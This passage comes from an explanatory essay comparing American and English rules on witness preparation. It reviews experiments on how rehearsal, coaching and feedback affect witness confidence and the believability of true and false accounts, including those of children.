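This explanation has less direct evidence than retrieval fluency. The closest is a 2020 experiment by Smalarz and Wells, which Lebensfeld and Smalarz report found that simply asking mistaken witnesses to testify can raise their confidence. The witnesses may have felt committed, but they may also have inferred that they had picked the right person, since prosecutors seldom call a witness who picked someone the police never suspected.

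The 1981 experiment has the same problem, because it compared a whole briefing with no briefing. The prosecutor advised witnesses about rehearsal, warned them about the defence lawyer and, by preparing them for a trial at all, implied that they had identified the suspect. Any of these could have raised their confidence. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against rehearsal itself than critics sometimes suppose.

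The implied confirmation could have had a large effect. A 2014 analysis that Lebensfeld and Smalarz cite combined more than 20 articles on feedback, with about 6,200 mock witnesses. Among mistaken witnesses, 6% reported very high confidence without feedback and about 29% with it. The confirmation need not be spoken. In an experiment by Steve Charman and Vanessa Quiroz, some of the people running a line-up knew which member was the suspect. They were far more likely than the others to smile when a witness picked him, and mistaken witnesses who picked the suspect became more confident. A friend who nods during a rehearsal could make Anna more confident in the same way, even if the practice itself did not.

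If confirmation is the main cause, a trainer who knows nothing about the case would do less harm than the prosecutor. If practice is the main cause, making that switch would help much less, because Anna could become surer by repeating her answers alone.

### Believing that one can handle the questions

A witness can also become more confident about testifying without becoming surer of what she saw. Cramer, Neal and Brodsky (2009) draw this distinction in *Self-efficacy and Confidence*. They use the psychologist Albert Bandura's term "self-efficacy", which means a person's belief that she can perform a particular task, in this case testifying effectively. Anna may be certain that the defendant took the bag and yet dread the questioning, or she may feel ready for it and still have doubts about his face.

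If Anna speaks steadily, jurors may think she is sure of the identification, when preparation has only made her believe she can cope with the lawyer. They cannot easily tell the two apart. Preparation could therefore make her apparent confidence a worse guide to accuracy even if it left her private certainty unchanged.

Cramer, Neal and colleagues (2010), in *Witness Self-Efficacy*, tested whether witnesses' belief in their ability to testify well is related to how jurors see them. They asked 41 students to describe a time when someone had unjustly accused them. Each student rated how well he or she could do 18 things in court, such as remain calm under cross-examination, and was then cross-examined on video for four to ten minutes. Afterward, 289 mock jurors rated the tapes.

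Students who rated themselves higher for poise, meaning self-control on the witness stand, seemed more credible to the jurors, who also said they were more likely to find those students not guilty. This held after the researchers controlled for how outgoing and generally self-confident the students were, but the relationship was modest and only just statistically significant. When the researchers divided credibility into parts, poise predicted how confident a student seemed, but not reliably how trustworthy or knowledgeable.

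Cramer and colleagues did not examine the content of the testimony, test whether training would raise the ratings, or include a group of students giving false accounts. Their study supports one part of the argument, that a witness's belief in her ability is linked to the impression she makes, but does not show whether that impression is deserved.

The list of 18 abilities includes both hiding nervousness and comfortably admitting uncertainty about an answer, so preparation could either mislead a jury or help it. A witness who learned only to hide her nervousness would give the jury less to judge her by, but one who learned to admit uncertainty would be more willing to say when she was unsure. A lawyer who wants a firm identification has a reason to spend more time on hiding nervousness.

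### Training innocent defendants

Boccaccini, Gordon and Brodsky (2005), in *Witness preparation training with real and simulated criminal defendants*, trained people to testify. In their first study, mock defendants testified twice on video about minor crimes they had been falsely accused of, and about half of them had training between the two sessions. In the second study, the researchers recorded eight clients of public defenders before and after training. Public defenders are lawyers whom American courts provide for people who cannot afford one.

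The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, describes a method in which the trainer records the witness testifying, watches the tape with her and praises three things she does well. The trainer then picks three new behaviours, explains and demonstrates each one, and has her practise them. For example, a witness who waves her arms might learn to keep her fingers interlaced on the table. The trainer records her again, gives more praise, and repeats the process until the witness feels able to testify. These steps concern delivery and include no check on whether her answers are true.

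In both studies, trained evaluators thought the defendants testified better and looked less guilty after preparation. The defendants used more of the delivery skills they had practised, but they also became less expressive, which the researchers had not intended. This may be partly because they were taught to keep their hands still instead of gesturing. The ratings in the first study suggested that better delivery made the defendants seem more credible, which in turn made them seem less likely to be guilty.

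The second study is weaker than the first. It had only eight people, and because it had no untrained group, some of the improvement may have come from testifying a second time. Still, it suggests that the method can work with people who face real charges as well as with volunteers.

People who favour preparation can reasonably cite the first study. The mock defendants were innocent, but before training they looked guiltier than they should have. Nervousness or a clumsy manner had presumably counted against them, and training reduced that disadvantage. The Jury Expert makes the same argument for witnesses in general, saying that preparation helps them "get out of their own way" and give a genuine, accurate message.

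Critics can cite the same study for their view because the training made defendants look less guilty by improving their delivery. The defendants had not found a better alibi or remembered anything new. A guilty defendant can also learn to sit still and speak calmly, so the method does not depend on the witness being right.

The study cannot settle this disagreement because all the mock defendants were innocent. Testing whether guilty defendants would gain as much requires preparing people whose accounts are false. Researchers have since done this with children coached to lie.

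## How American and English law draw the line

American and English lawyers work in the same kind of trial but follow opposite rules about rehearsal. An American lawyer who calls a witness without preparing her may be failing in a professional duty, while an English barrister who rehearses a witness's evidence with her breaks a rule of conduct. Both systems forbid lawyers to ask a witness to lie, but they disagree about how a lawyer may prepare a witness who means to tell the truth, or who has given the lawyer no reason to think otherwise.

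### The American duty to prepare

The American Bar Association's ethics committee issued the main recent statement of the American position, Formal Opinion 508, in August 2023. The association publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adapt into their own binding rules, and the committee advises lawyers on how the Model Rules apply.

The committee starts with the duty of competence. Model Rule 1.1 requires thorough preparation and Rule 1.3 requires diligence, so a lawyer who fails to prepare a witness would often be acting unethically. The trial lawyer Daniel Small, in a chapter also called *The Ethics of Witness Preparation*, defends the practice as a way to offset an experienced questioner's advantage over the witness. Ellison similarly complains that inexperienced witnesses in England are at a disadvantage, but she wants only familiarisation, whereas American lawyers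 may do far more.

The main limit is on false testimony. Rule 3.4(b) forbids a lawyer to advise or help a witness to testify falsely, and Rule 3.3 forbids offering evidence the lawyer knows is false. Rule 8.4 adds broader bans on dishonesty and on conduct that prejudices the administration of justice.

Within these limits, the committee allows lawyers "a fair amount of latitude". Some of what it allows would count as familiarisation in England too. Anna's lawyer may remind her that she will be under oath, tell her to wait for the end of each question, and warn her not to guess. The lawyer may also explain that "I do not recall" can be a truthful answer. But the lawyer may not tell her that the less she recalls, the better, because that encourages her to lie about her memory.

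Other items on the list go well beyond familiarisation. The lawyer may explain the strategy of the case and refresh Anna's memory with documents. The lawyer may also tell her what other witnesses will probably say and explore her own version in light of it, go through likely lines of cross-examination, and suggest words that make her meaning clear.

The list does not mention a full practice run of the answers. But the committee takes many of its items from the *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary of American rules, and the New York State Bar Association's *(You Make Me Feel Like) A Natural Witness* says the *Restatement* permits rehearsing testimony. The committee notes, however, that except in extreme cases the law has no definite answer on how far a lawyer may script otherwise truthful testimony. It cites an Illinois case in which a federal court decided that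 question-and-answer scripts were not prohibited coaching.

Most of the committee's examples of misconduct are flagrant. A New York court disbarred a lawyer who had told a witness to "downplay" how many times they had met to prepare. A disciplinary court found that a California prosecutor's secret coaching of a pathologist had "tampered with the heart" of the testimony. Lawyers may not pay witnesses for testimony, even if it is true, and Nevada suspended a lawyer who had offered $7,000 for "honest testimony" in support of certain facts.

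The New York case bears directly on cross-examination. An opposing lawyer can ask a witness how much she prepared, but the question is useful only if she answers honestly.

### Help during the testimony

The committee took up the subject partly because many hearings had moved online. It worries that someone off camera can help a witness while she is answering. Video does not make coaching before a hearing much more likely, since that has always happened in private.

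Lawyers have already coached witnesses during testimony. During a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial, a Florida lawyer texted a witness directions on how to respond, then sent some of the messages to the opposing lawyer by mistake. In a Massachusetts case, a lawyer heard opposing counsel give a client an answer off camera, checked the footage and found 50 more instances. An Arizona lawyer used a chat window to instruct a client during cross-examination at trial. Bristows' *Witness coaching 2.0* describes a witness in a courtroom who received live coaching under cross-examination through smart glasses connected to his phone.

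The committee suggests several precautions. The first is skilful cross-examination, and others include agreed rules for remote depositions and court orders that testimony continue without a break.

### Changing testimony without asking for a lie

Opinion 508 opens with a scene from the television series *Deadwood*. Jack McCall has shot Wild Bill Hickok in front of a saloon full of people. McCall's lawyer asks him whether Hickok ever killed a relative of McCall's, possibly "a brother in Abilene". McCall smirks and repeats the words, and the lawyer pats him on the knee and leaves. The lawyer has given McCall a story by asking only questions.

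McCall knows that he is making up his story, but preparation can also change the story of a witness who is trying to be truthful. Wydick (1995), in *The Ethics of Witness Coaching*, defines coaching as conduct by a lawyer that alters a witness's story about the events. Because this definition depends on the effect, it covers a lawyer who never meant to change anything. Wydick also points out that interviewing a witness and preparing her to testify blend together in practice, and that a lawyer who gets only one meeting must do both at once. This makes it hard to forbid preparation while allowing interviews.

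Small thinks a few academics, including Wydick, take the extreme view that all preparation distorts the truth. A lawyer can accept Wydick's definition without going that far, because some conversations with a witness do not change her story.

*Witness Preparation: Regulating the Profession's "Dirty Little Secret"* (Flowers, 2011) cites the legal scholar John Applegate, who described the most difficult case in 1989. Preparation can change a witness's actual memory, he noted, and the other side will often fail to discredit the resulting testimony because the witness sincerely believes it. Unlike a liar, she does not have to keep true and false versions apart under cross-examination, so she can defend her account without strain.

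A change of wording may be enough to start this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island (2017) gives an example in its training slides for lawyers. A witness to a stabbing says that it happened several times, "maybe two or three". The lawyer replies that the witness really means that the client was being severely beaten and responded by stabbing his attacker. The witness says yes. The lawyer has described the stabbing as self-defence, and the witness may well use the same language in court. The slides recommend the "utmost caution" about suggesting changes in a witness's choice of words, which is much more cautious advice than the committee's list.

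Flowers, a former prosecutor, argues that the Model Rules hardly touch such cases because they depend on what the lawyer knows. Courts have disagreed about what counts as knowing that testimony is false. Some have required knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, some a firm factual basis, and some only a good-faith basis. Under any of these tests, a lawyer who helps to create a false memory without realising it has probably broken no rule about false testimony. Flowers cites another scholar who thinks the knowledge standard encourages lawyers to stay ignorant.

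American law has not always judged witness preparation by whether the lawyer knew the testimony was false. In an 1880 case, New York's highest court wrote that a lawyer should draw the facts out of a witness and not "pour them into him". New York Legal Ethics' *England & U.S*, a comparison of the two systems, says the court found that the truth of the testimony was not an adequate measure of whether the lawyer had prepared the witness properly. It suggests that if the English rules are too strict, New York's are too loose.

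Flowers proposes a middle course that would ban certain methods whatever the lawyer intended. Prosecutors and defence lawyers would take a witness's complete statement before discussing the law with her, and would not normally prepare two witnesses together. Where identity is in dispute, a prosecutor would not normally tell a witness what the defendant looks like now. This rule would keep Anna from learning, the week before trial, that the defendant has grown a beard. She could still practise her answers, so it would do little about the rise in confidence that worries critics of rehearsal.

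American prosecutors commonly prepare witnesses in groups, especially police witnesses, according to Flowers. Courts that have considered the practice have mostly discussed how the other side could use the meeting in cross-examination, rather than whether the meeting was proper. In *United States v. Ebens*, a civil rights activist had brought several witnesses together. One of them had earlier denied hearing racial slurs, but left the meeting persuaded that he had heard them. The appeal court held that the defendants should have been allowed to put a recording of the meeting in evidence. This remedy depended on a recording, which lawyers seldom make when they prepare witnesses.

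### The Yarl's Wood officers

The leading English case, *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)* (2005), also involved group training. It arose from a riot on the night of 14 February 2002 at Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre in Bedfordshire that had opened about three months earlier. According to the Court of Appeal, the riot started after officers restrained a woman who was refusing to move away from a locked door between two wings. Male detainees who could see her through the window from the other side smashed the glass. The violence lasted for hours, and fire destroyed about half of the building.

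Prosecutors charged some detainees with violent disorder. The prosecution case depended largely on officers who worked for Group 4, the company that ran the centre. Before the trial, Group 4's solicitors arranged training for some of these officers. *Regina v Momodou and Limani*, a digest of the case, records that the officers practised giving evidence about a fictional scenario designed to reflect some of the real incidents. The barrister Christopher Coltart (2025) calls the resemblance "disarming".

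After a trial of almost four months, the jury convicted Henry Momodou and Beher Limani. They appealed, arguing among other things that the training had made the trial unfair. The judges dismissed the appeals because the jury had heard about the training and the trial judge had condemned it, but they also set out what lawyers may and may not do.

### Why the judges banned training

The ban extends an older rule that witnesses should not discuss their evidence with one another or see one another's statements. A trainer, like another witness, can influence what a witness says. In the passage that the Court of Appeal quoted again in 2026, the judges said that a witness should give their own evidence, "so far as practicable uninfluenced by what anyone else has said".

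The judges thought that even a neutral trainer's hints could lead an honest witness to change her emphasis without realizing it, and could show a dishonest witness how to improve her account. Training several witnesses together makes both dangers much greater, because each witness hears what the others remember. Honest witnesses may adjust their memories to match the others', and dishonest ones can agree on a story.

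Witnesses who practise together could easily settle on a single version of events, which would hide disagreements like those among the officers about the broken window at Yarl's Wood. One officer saw Momodou punching the glass. Another believed that a piece of metal Momodou had been holding broke it, a third thought it was a chair leg, and a fourth blamed a different defendant. Such disagreements help a jury judge how well each officer could see. In this case they reached the jury, so the training had not removed them.

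The judges conceded that none of this was inevitable, but they banned training in criminal cases because they thought the risk was constant. Their approach makes sense if the damage is hard to find afterwards, because a court that waited for proof of harm would catch only the most obvious cases.

Flowers quotes a similar defence of the English approach by the barrister Michael Hill. He said that a witness whom an advocate questions before trial is liable to replace her own recollection with the advocate's perception of events. Like the judges in *Momodou*, he was concerned about the content of the evidence.

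Experiments give some support to the idea that a trainer can influence a witness without meaning to. For example, witnesses became more confident when the person running a line-up smiled at their choice. But research on rehearsal suggests a danger that the judges did not discuss in the passage. In Shaw's experiments and the 1981 study of the prosecutor's briefing, witnesses became surer of wrong answers they had already given. A trainer could therefore leave Anna's account unchanged and still make it harder for a jury to see that she was mistaken.

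### What an English barrister may do

The Bar Council turned the judgment into practical advice, which it last reviewed in November 2025. The binding rule behind the advice, Rule C9.4 of the barristers' code, forbids barristers to "rehearse, practise with or coach a witness in respect of their evidence". Unlike the American rule, Rule C9.4 applies whether or not the evidence is true.

The Bar Council says lawyers should welcome familiarisation, because a witness who knows the layout of the court and the order of events can give her best evidence without any risk to its independence. For programmes that outside companies run in criminal cases, it repeats the safeguards that The Independent's *Friday Law Report* (2005) listed at the time of the judgment. A solicitor or barrister should normally supervise, and nobody involved may have personal knowledge of the matters in dispute. The organisers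 must keep attendance records and all the written material. If a witness starts discussing the real case, the trainer must stop the conversation and explain why.

A barrister may conduct a mock cross-examination as part of such a programme, but only under strict conditions:

- Its sole purpose must be to make the witness more familiar with the process of giving evidence and more confident in it.
- There must be no risk that it will help the witness give her evidence a "specious quality", which Coltart explains as sounding plausible when the evidence is incorrect.
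- Its facts must not be the same as, or similar to, those of any current or impending case in which a participant is likely to testify.
- The barrister must not rehearse or coach the witness on her own evidence.

In criminal cases, the barrister should also not be involved in the coming trial. The Bar Council considers it good practice for participants to confirm in writing that the exercise does not resemble their case. The training at Yarl's Wood would have been unacceptable simply because its facts resembled those of the case.

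The condition about specious quality is difficult to apply. The phrase appears in *Regina v Salisbury*, where the judge found that witnesses on a course had gained only a rudimentary understanding of what was to come, without learning how to make their evidence specious. But a mock cross-examination is meant to make a witness more confident about testifying, and the research on poise suggests that jurors may mistake this for confidence in the facts. If a barrister must refuse whenever there is any risk of that, hardly any mock cross-examination would be allowed. In practice, the ban on similar facts is probably the main limit, because a barrister can check for similarity by comparing two sets of papers.

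The defence must tell the judge and the prosecution about any familiarisation programme that an outside company provides. Coltart objects that no statute requires this and that disclosure exposes a defendant to hostile questions about the training in front of the jury. He suggests disclosing the materials and then asking the judge to rule before trial that nobody may mention training that followed the guidance. The Bar Council advises that the duty also applies to prosecution programmes, because the integrity of the trial is at stake.

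### Civil cases and the gaps in the English rule

No English court has decided whether *Momodou* applies in full to civil cases. The Bar Council advises barristers to assume that its general principles do, and it sets the same basic conditions for mock cross-examination. In civil cases, unlike criminal ones, no authority obliges the parties to volunteer that a witness has attended a course, although in at least one case the court demanded an account of the training.

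The Bar Council also says that a lawyer in a civil case may ask a witness about topics that could arise in cross-examination and discuss weaknesses in the evidence, but may not practise the questions with the witness or tell the witness the "right" answer. If an anxious witness in a family case asks what to expect, a barrister can probably say that the witness may have to explain why the child should live with a particular parent, but the barrister should not go into detail.

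English lawyers have another, larger influence on civil evidence through the written statement that replaces a witness's examination-in-chief, which barristers typically help to draft. The statement must be in the witness's own words if practicable, and nobody may press her to change her account. But a barrister may point out evidence that conflicts with hers and say that a court may find part of her account hard to accept. In criminal cases too, the Bar Council sees nothing improper in drawing a witness's attention to conflicting evidence. This fits awkwardly with the judges' insistence that witnesses should remain uninfluenced by what others have said.

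Some English barristers are also qualified in New York and so are subject to both systems. Their English regulator has indicated informally that it would not ordinarily enforce its rules against them when they act as New York attorneys under different standards. But if a witness might also testify in related English proceedings, the Bar Council tells these barristers to avoid any coaching that would be unacceptable in England.

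### Ten practice questions

Suppose a lawyer meets Anna a week before the trial and asks her ten questions the defence will probably ask, such as how far away she was, whether the terrace was lit and how long she saw his face. The lawyer suggests no answers and changes none of her words, but tells her to look up, slow down and stop twisting her ring. They repeat the questions until she answers smoothly.

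In the United States, this is ordinary preparation. The lawyer may identify likely questions, advise Anna on her demeanour and rehearse her testimony. Nobody has asked her to say anything false. Even if she picked out the wrong man, the lawyer has done nothing wrong unless the lawyer knew she had.

An English barrister could not do this in a criminal case. The questions are about Anna's own evidence, so asking her to practise the answers breaks Rule C9.4 however careful the barrister is about the wording. In a civil claim over the stolen laptop, the barrister could ask her about the lighting to find out what she remembers, or discuss it as a weakness in the case, but could not repeat the question as practice for the trial. An independent barrister could instead ask her ten questions about an invented car accident and give the same general advice about speaking slowly and clearly.

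| What the lawyer does | American rules | English rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Anna to say so if she does not understand a question | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cross-examines her about an invented car accident | Allowed | Allowed under strict conditions |
| Practises ten likely questions and corrects only her manner | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Suggests "I saw his face clearly" in place of "I caught a glimpse of him" | Allowed if it makes her true meaning clearer | Forbidden |
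| Tells her to say she saw his face, knowing that she did not | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The row about wording shows a practical weakness of the American rule. Whether the new phrase is clearer or false depends on what Anna saw, and the lawyer was not there. The English rule is easier to apply because it depends only on whether the lawyer suggested words or practised Anna's evidence with her, which somebody could establish from a recording without knowing who stole the laptop. But the English rule also forbids practice that would have helped Anna if she was right.

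### What each rule assumes about cross-examination

The American rule leaves much of the work of exposing bad preparation to the opposing lawyer. The Supreme Court explained why in *Geders v. United States* (1976), a case about an order that barred a defendant from speaking to his lawyer during a long break in his testimony. The court said that an opposing lawyer "is not without weapons to cope with 'coached' witnesses", a passage the American Bar Association quotes. A prosecutor could ask the defendant about any coaching and use the answers to attack his credibility in the closing speech.

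Sisk (2025), in *Addressing Witness Coaching by Cross-Examination*, builds on this to argue against relying on professional discipline. Cross-examination lets the jury hear about doubtful preparation as well as clearly unethical preparation, and decide how much it matters, whereas disciplinary proceedings usually come too late to help the jury in the case. Lawyers who expect a witness to be questioned about preparation may also be more careful about what they say to that witness in private.

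For this to work, the opposing lawyer must find out what happened during preparation. Flowers cites scholars who doubt that cross-examination will reliably reveal it, because preparation usually takes place in private. Flowers also cites a 2003 appeal decision that protected preparation from disclosure. Anna can also only describe what she noticed. She may remember that the lawyer told her to slow down, but not that the lawyer nodded when she said "saw".

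The jury must then know how to use the information. Most witnesses called by American lawyers have had some preparation, so Anna's admission that she prepared does little to distinguish her from a witness who is right. The closest experimental test is the 2022 study of feedback, in which cross-examination about the feedback did not help people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. That study did not involve rehearsal, and a skilled lawyer with a recording might do better, but the result is evidence against the American assumption.

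Using cross-examination as the safeguard is also circular. A lawyer prepares Anna to withstand cross-examination, and the better the preparation works, the less the opponent can do to reveal its effects. This problem does not affect documents or physical evidence, so the American assumption is safest in cases that have plenty of both.

The English rule rests on the opposite assumption, that cross-examination often cannot separate what a witness remembered from what training added. Applegate's sincere witness is the best argument for the rule. If she no longer knows that her memory has changed, no question will make her admit it, so preventing the change is the only reliable protection.

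But prevention has drawbacks, and justifying the English rule despite them requires further assumptions. One is that familiarisation gives honest witnesses most of the help they need. The booklet experiments offer only mixed support for that, and even children who practised with feedback were less accurate after cross-examination. Some witnesses will therefore abandon accurate answers that they might have kept after ten practice questions.

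Another assumption is that banning lawyers from rehearsing witnesses keeps rehearsal reasonably rare. A witness can practise alone, with a friend or, as the complainant in *R v FGD* apparently did, with an AI chatbot. The courts disapprove of such coaching too, but they have less control over a witness at home than over a barrister who could lose their licence. Determined liars are perhaps the most likely to practise in secret, while conscientious witnesses obey the instruction not to. If so, the ban could lower the share of true accounts that hold firm by more than the share of false ones, which would reduce the diagnostic ratio it was meant to protect. The English judges could answer that a liar who practises without a lawyer will often prepare for the wrong questions.

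## Whether preparation helps liars as much as truth-tellers

Because England bans rehearsal, some honest witnesses give up accurate answers under cross-examination that practice might have helped them stick to. The ban is easier to justify if practice would also have helped liars stick to false accounts. Many experiments prepare only people who are trying to be accurate, but psychologists have also prepared liars, most of them children. Overall, the liars gained about as much as the truth-tellers, but the results vary with age and there is little evidence on adults.

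### Why equal help can weaken the test

Preparation can make cross-examination less diagnostic even if it helps accurate and inaccurate witnesses equally. Suppose again that 60% of accurate witnesses and 30% of inaccurate ones hold firm without preparation, a diagnostic ratio of 2. If preparation adds 20 percentage points to each group, 80% and 50% hold firm, and the ratio drops to 1.6. It would stay at 2 only if the inaccurate group rose to 40% instead of 50%.

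The ratio falls whenever preparation raises the share of false accounts that pass by a larger proportion than the share of true accounts that pass. In this example, the share that passed grew by a third in the accurate group and by two thirds in the inaccurate group. If liars start with a lower pass rate, preparation weakens the test even when both groups gain the same number of points.

After preparation, though, giving way is better evidence that a witness is inaccurate, even if the jury sees it happen less. Before preparation, inaccurate witnesses give way 1.75 times as often as accurate ones (70% compared with 40%). Afterwards, the ratio rises to 2.5 (50% compared with 20%).

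If unprepared liars and truth-tellers do equally well under cross-examination, their performance doesn't help tell them apart, and preparation that helps both equally doesn't change that. The harm from preparation therefore depends partly on how well cross-examination distinguishes the two groups when neither has practised.

### Children who face cross-examination without practice

*The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016) compared children who were lying with children telling the truth. The children, aged 6 to 11, each played three computer games with a parent who was working with the researchers. Half of the parents coached their children to say that two activities had taken place when they had not. In the other pairs, both activities took place and there was no coaching.

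Of the 65 children who took part, the researchers kept the 56 who said in a first interview that both activities had happened, so liars and truth-tellers went into cross-examination with the same story. Nobody had prepared either group for the challenges.

The children who lied became more accurate under cross-examination because some of them withdrew their false claims, but the truth-tellers became less accurate by a similar amount because they withdrew true ones. Whether a child withdrew a claim therefore revealed almost nothing about whether she was lying, which implies a diagnostic ratio close to 1. Neutral questions did not distinguish the liars from the truth-tellers either, since the children tended to repeat what they had said before, true or false.

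Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, found a similar pattern with accusations. They staged an event for 149 children, aged about 6 or 9. They coached some to report wrongdoing they had not seen, and others to deny wrongdoing they had seen. The rest saw the wrongdoing and were not coached. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview, and cross-examination was then more effective than repeating that interview at getting them to tell the truth.

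This supports the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore's claim that cross-examination is "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of the truth". But cross-examination also led children who had told the truth to take back their accusations.

The usual style of questioning may be partly to blame. *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports* (Fogliati, 2014) describes an experiment with 157 children aged 8 to 10, in which an alternative form of cross-examination was as good as the conventional form at exposing coached accusations and better at preserving true ones. Using it would raise the diagnostic ratio without any witness preparation.

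Saykaly (2015), in *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports*, tried hard questions that did not suggest an answer, such as asking children aged 9 to 12 to go through events in reverse order. Truth-tellers kept to their accounts more easily than liars did, but this difference barely helped the adults who judged them. The adults were right 49.4% of the time after direct examination and 52.3% after cross-examination, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

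These results suggest a limit to how much practice can weaken the cross-examination of children. If conventional questioning doesn't separate unprepared liars from truth-tellers, practice cannot make it less able to do so. Practice can still change how many true and false accounts children maintain under questioning.

### Practice for children who are lying

Researchers tested this with 82 children aged 6 to 11, who again played three computer games with a parent. This time every parent coached the child to lie about two activities. The researchers kept only the 79 children who told at least one of the lies in the first interview. Just before cross-examination, half had the practice session for children, in which an adult asks lawyer-like questions on an unrelated topic and gives feedback.

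As in earlier experiments, practice helped the children stick to their true answers when the interviewer challenged them. It also appeared to help them keep up their lies.

The session seems to have taught the children that they could disagree with an adult who challenged them, and they applied this to whatever they had decided to say. It had not simply made them more honest, since the same children gave both kinds of answer.

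This may explain why the result differs from that of Righarts and her colleagues, whose prepared children kept more of their correct answers but no more of their incorrect ones, which were honest mistakes. Unlike a child who has set out to defend a lie, a child who is trying to be accurate has little reason to defend an answer she is unsure of.

The result also shows a limit of having a stranger run the session. Someone who knows nothing about the case cannot tell which of the child's answers are lies, so they cannot strengthen only the true ones. The same is true of an English barrister who cross-examines Anna about an invented car accident. If she once lost a job because of the defendant and made up her story about the laptop for that reason, she may still learn to stay calm and ask for a clearer question.

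This single experiment is limited evidence. The researchers concluded only that practice may help some dishonest children. The practice session came right before cross-examination, and its benefit to truthful children shrinks with delay, so its benefit to liars may shrink too. The dishonest children had lied about a game at a parent's request, and they lost nothing if they abandoned the lie. The researchers counted answers, so the results do not show whether a jury would have believed the children.

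A court might still want practice even if it helps liars and truth-tellers equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that practice raises the share of children who hold firm under cross-examination from 40% to 70% in both groups. The jury then can't use firmness to tell liars from truth-tellers, with or without practice. If 90 of 100 children are truthful, practice helps 27 more truthful children and 3 more liars hold firm. If only 50 are truthful, it helps 15 more of each. Many people would accept the first result and reject the second, especially if a false account could send someone to prison.

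### Parents who rehearse the story

Parents can also help a child prepare the lie itself, which practice on an unrelated topic does not do. In *Detecting Children's Lies*, Warren, Dodd and colleagues (2012) gave each of 514 students a transcript of an interview in which a child described an injury that needed emergency treatment. Some of the children had really been injured. Others had invented the injury, either on the spot, after thinking about the story alone for a day, or after working on it with their parents for four days.

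Of the students who read a true account, 48% believed it. About half believed the lies that children had told without help, whether or not the child had a day to think first. But 74% believed the lies that parents had coached.

None of the truthful children in that experiment were coached, so it could not show whether coaching would have helped them as much. Warren, Bakhtiar and colleagues (2015), in *Adults’ Detection of Deception in Children*, tested this with 96 children aged 5 to 14. Half described a real injury and half an invented one. In each group, the researchers asked half the parents to practise the story with their child for 10 to 20 minutes a day over four days.

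The preparation involved both rehearsal and coaching. The parents got a list of points to cover, including the weather, what people were wearing, who saw the accident, what anyone said and how the child got to the hospital. They also had to help the child find the most convincing way to tell the story.

Each of 1,074 students then read one transcript and decided whether the child was lying. If being believed counts as passing the test, the results give these ratios:

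| Age and preparation | True accounts believed | False accounts believed | Diagnostic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, uncoached | 48.4% | 44.9% | 1.08 |
| All ages, coached | 56.6% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| 5 to 7, uncoached | 45.8% | 39.8% | 1.15 |
| 5 to 7, coached | 53.5% | 34.9% | 1.53 |
| 8 to 10, uncoached | 50.5% | 46.1% | 1.10 |
| 8 to 10, coached | 71.2% | 64.8% | 1.10 |
| 11 to 14, uncoached | 48.0% | 48.7% | 0.99 |
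| 11 to 14, coached | 49.3% | 67.3% | 0.73 |

Across all ages, coaching raised belief in true accounts by about 8 percentage points and belief in false ones by about 12. The rise for false accounts was statistically significant and the rise for true ones fell just short, but this does not show that liars gained more. Coaching had no significant effect on how often the students were right overall, and the drop in the ratio from 1.08 to 0.99 could easily be due to chance. The students could hardly tell true accounts from false ones even without coaching, so there was little room for coaching to make them less accurate.

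Among the youngest children, coaching seems to have helped only those who were telling the truth. The researchers suggest that young liars had too much to manage at once, including the story, the parent's suggestions and the interviewer's questions, and ended up saying contradictory or unbelievable things. Coaching made children aged 8 to 10 much more believable whether or not they were lying.

In the oldest group, coaching helped only the liars. A ratio of 0.73 means that if true and false accounts were equally common, a coached child of this age whom a reader believed was more likely to be lying than telling the truth. The coached true stories may have sounded too perfect, or parents may have worked less hard on a story their child already knew. The researchers could not check either explanation because nobody recorded the coaching.

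The statistical support for these age differences is limited. The researchers found no significant three-way interaction between age, truth and coaching, so they could not show that coaching made children in general more believable at some ages than at others. The effect of coaching on how often students were right did vary with age, which corresponds to the changing ratios, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.04). Each percentage for a single age group also came from only eight children, so one or two gifted storytellers could have changed a ratio considerably, even though hundreds of students judged the stories.

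The students also read transcripts of friendly interviews, in which nobody tried to discredit the child's story. The ratios measure how coaching affects belief in an account before cross-examination, and a coached lie that reads well might still be exposed once a lawyer challenges it.

According to Warren and colleagues, a 2006 experiment by Victoria Talwar and her co-workers did include cross-examination. Children aged 4 to 7 went over a true or false story with their parents several times, about an event such as a fishing trip. Adults then watched a video of each child being interviewed and then cross-examined. They judged 72.5% of the children to be truthful, and their judgments were right 51% of the time.

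If half of the stories were true, those two figures imply that the adults believed about 73.5% of the true stories and 71.5% of the false ones, a ratio of 1.03. So cross-examination did not let the adults pick out the coached liars. But every child had practised with a parent, so the experiment cannot show whether the adults would have done better with uncoached children.

Talwar's young liars were also more convincing than the 5- to 7-year-olds who described invented injuries. Most of the stories in Talwar's study were about pleasant events, which may be easier to make up, and the adults saw the children instead of reading their words.

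Consistency may explain why coaching works. In the 2012 experiment, Warren and colleagues suggested that parents had pointed out contradictions, which a child thinking alone would probably miss. Later research on children's transcripts supports this. Readers more often judged inconsistent accounts to be false, and coaching made no further difference to belief once the researchers accounted for consistency. Lawyers also look for inconsistency in cross-examination, so a parent who removes contradictions from a false story removes some of their best grounds for challenging it.

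Coaching also made the students in the 2015 experiment slightly more confident in their verdicts, though their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

### Liars who know what the test looks for

A liar can prepare more precisely if she knows how people will judge her account. In several European countries, experts assess children's statements with a method called Criteria-Based Content Analysis. They look for 19 features, including quoted conversation, unusual details and admissions of forgetting, that they expect to find more often in memories of real events than in inventions.

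Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, in *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, tested whether people could learn to meet the criteria. They recruited 180 people, from 6-year-olds to university students. Some played the game Connect 4 with a researcher while another person came in and wiped a blackboard. The others had to pretend this had happened. Everyone could win money or a present by convincing an interviewer.

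Half of the participants were told only to give plenty of detail. The rest also learned about particular criteria. For example, the researcher advised liars to invent a remark by the person who came in, to describe something unexpected, such as dropping some of the discs, and to say how they felt. The liars then practised the story, and the researcher asked questions to prompt anything missing. They also learned that the interviewer would be more likely to believe them if they admitted forgetting something.

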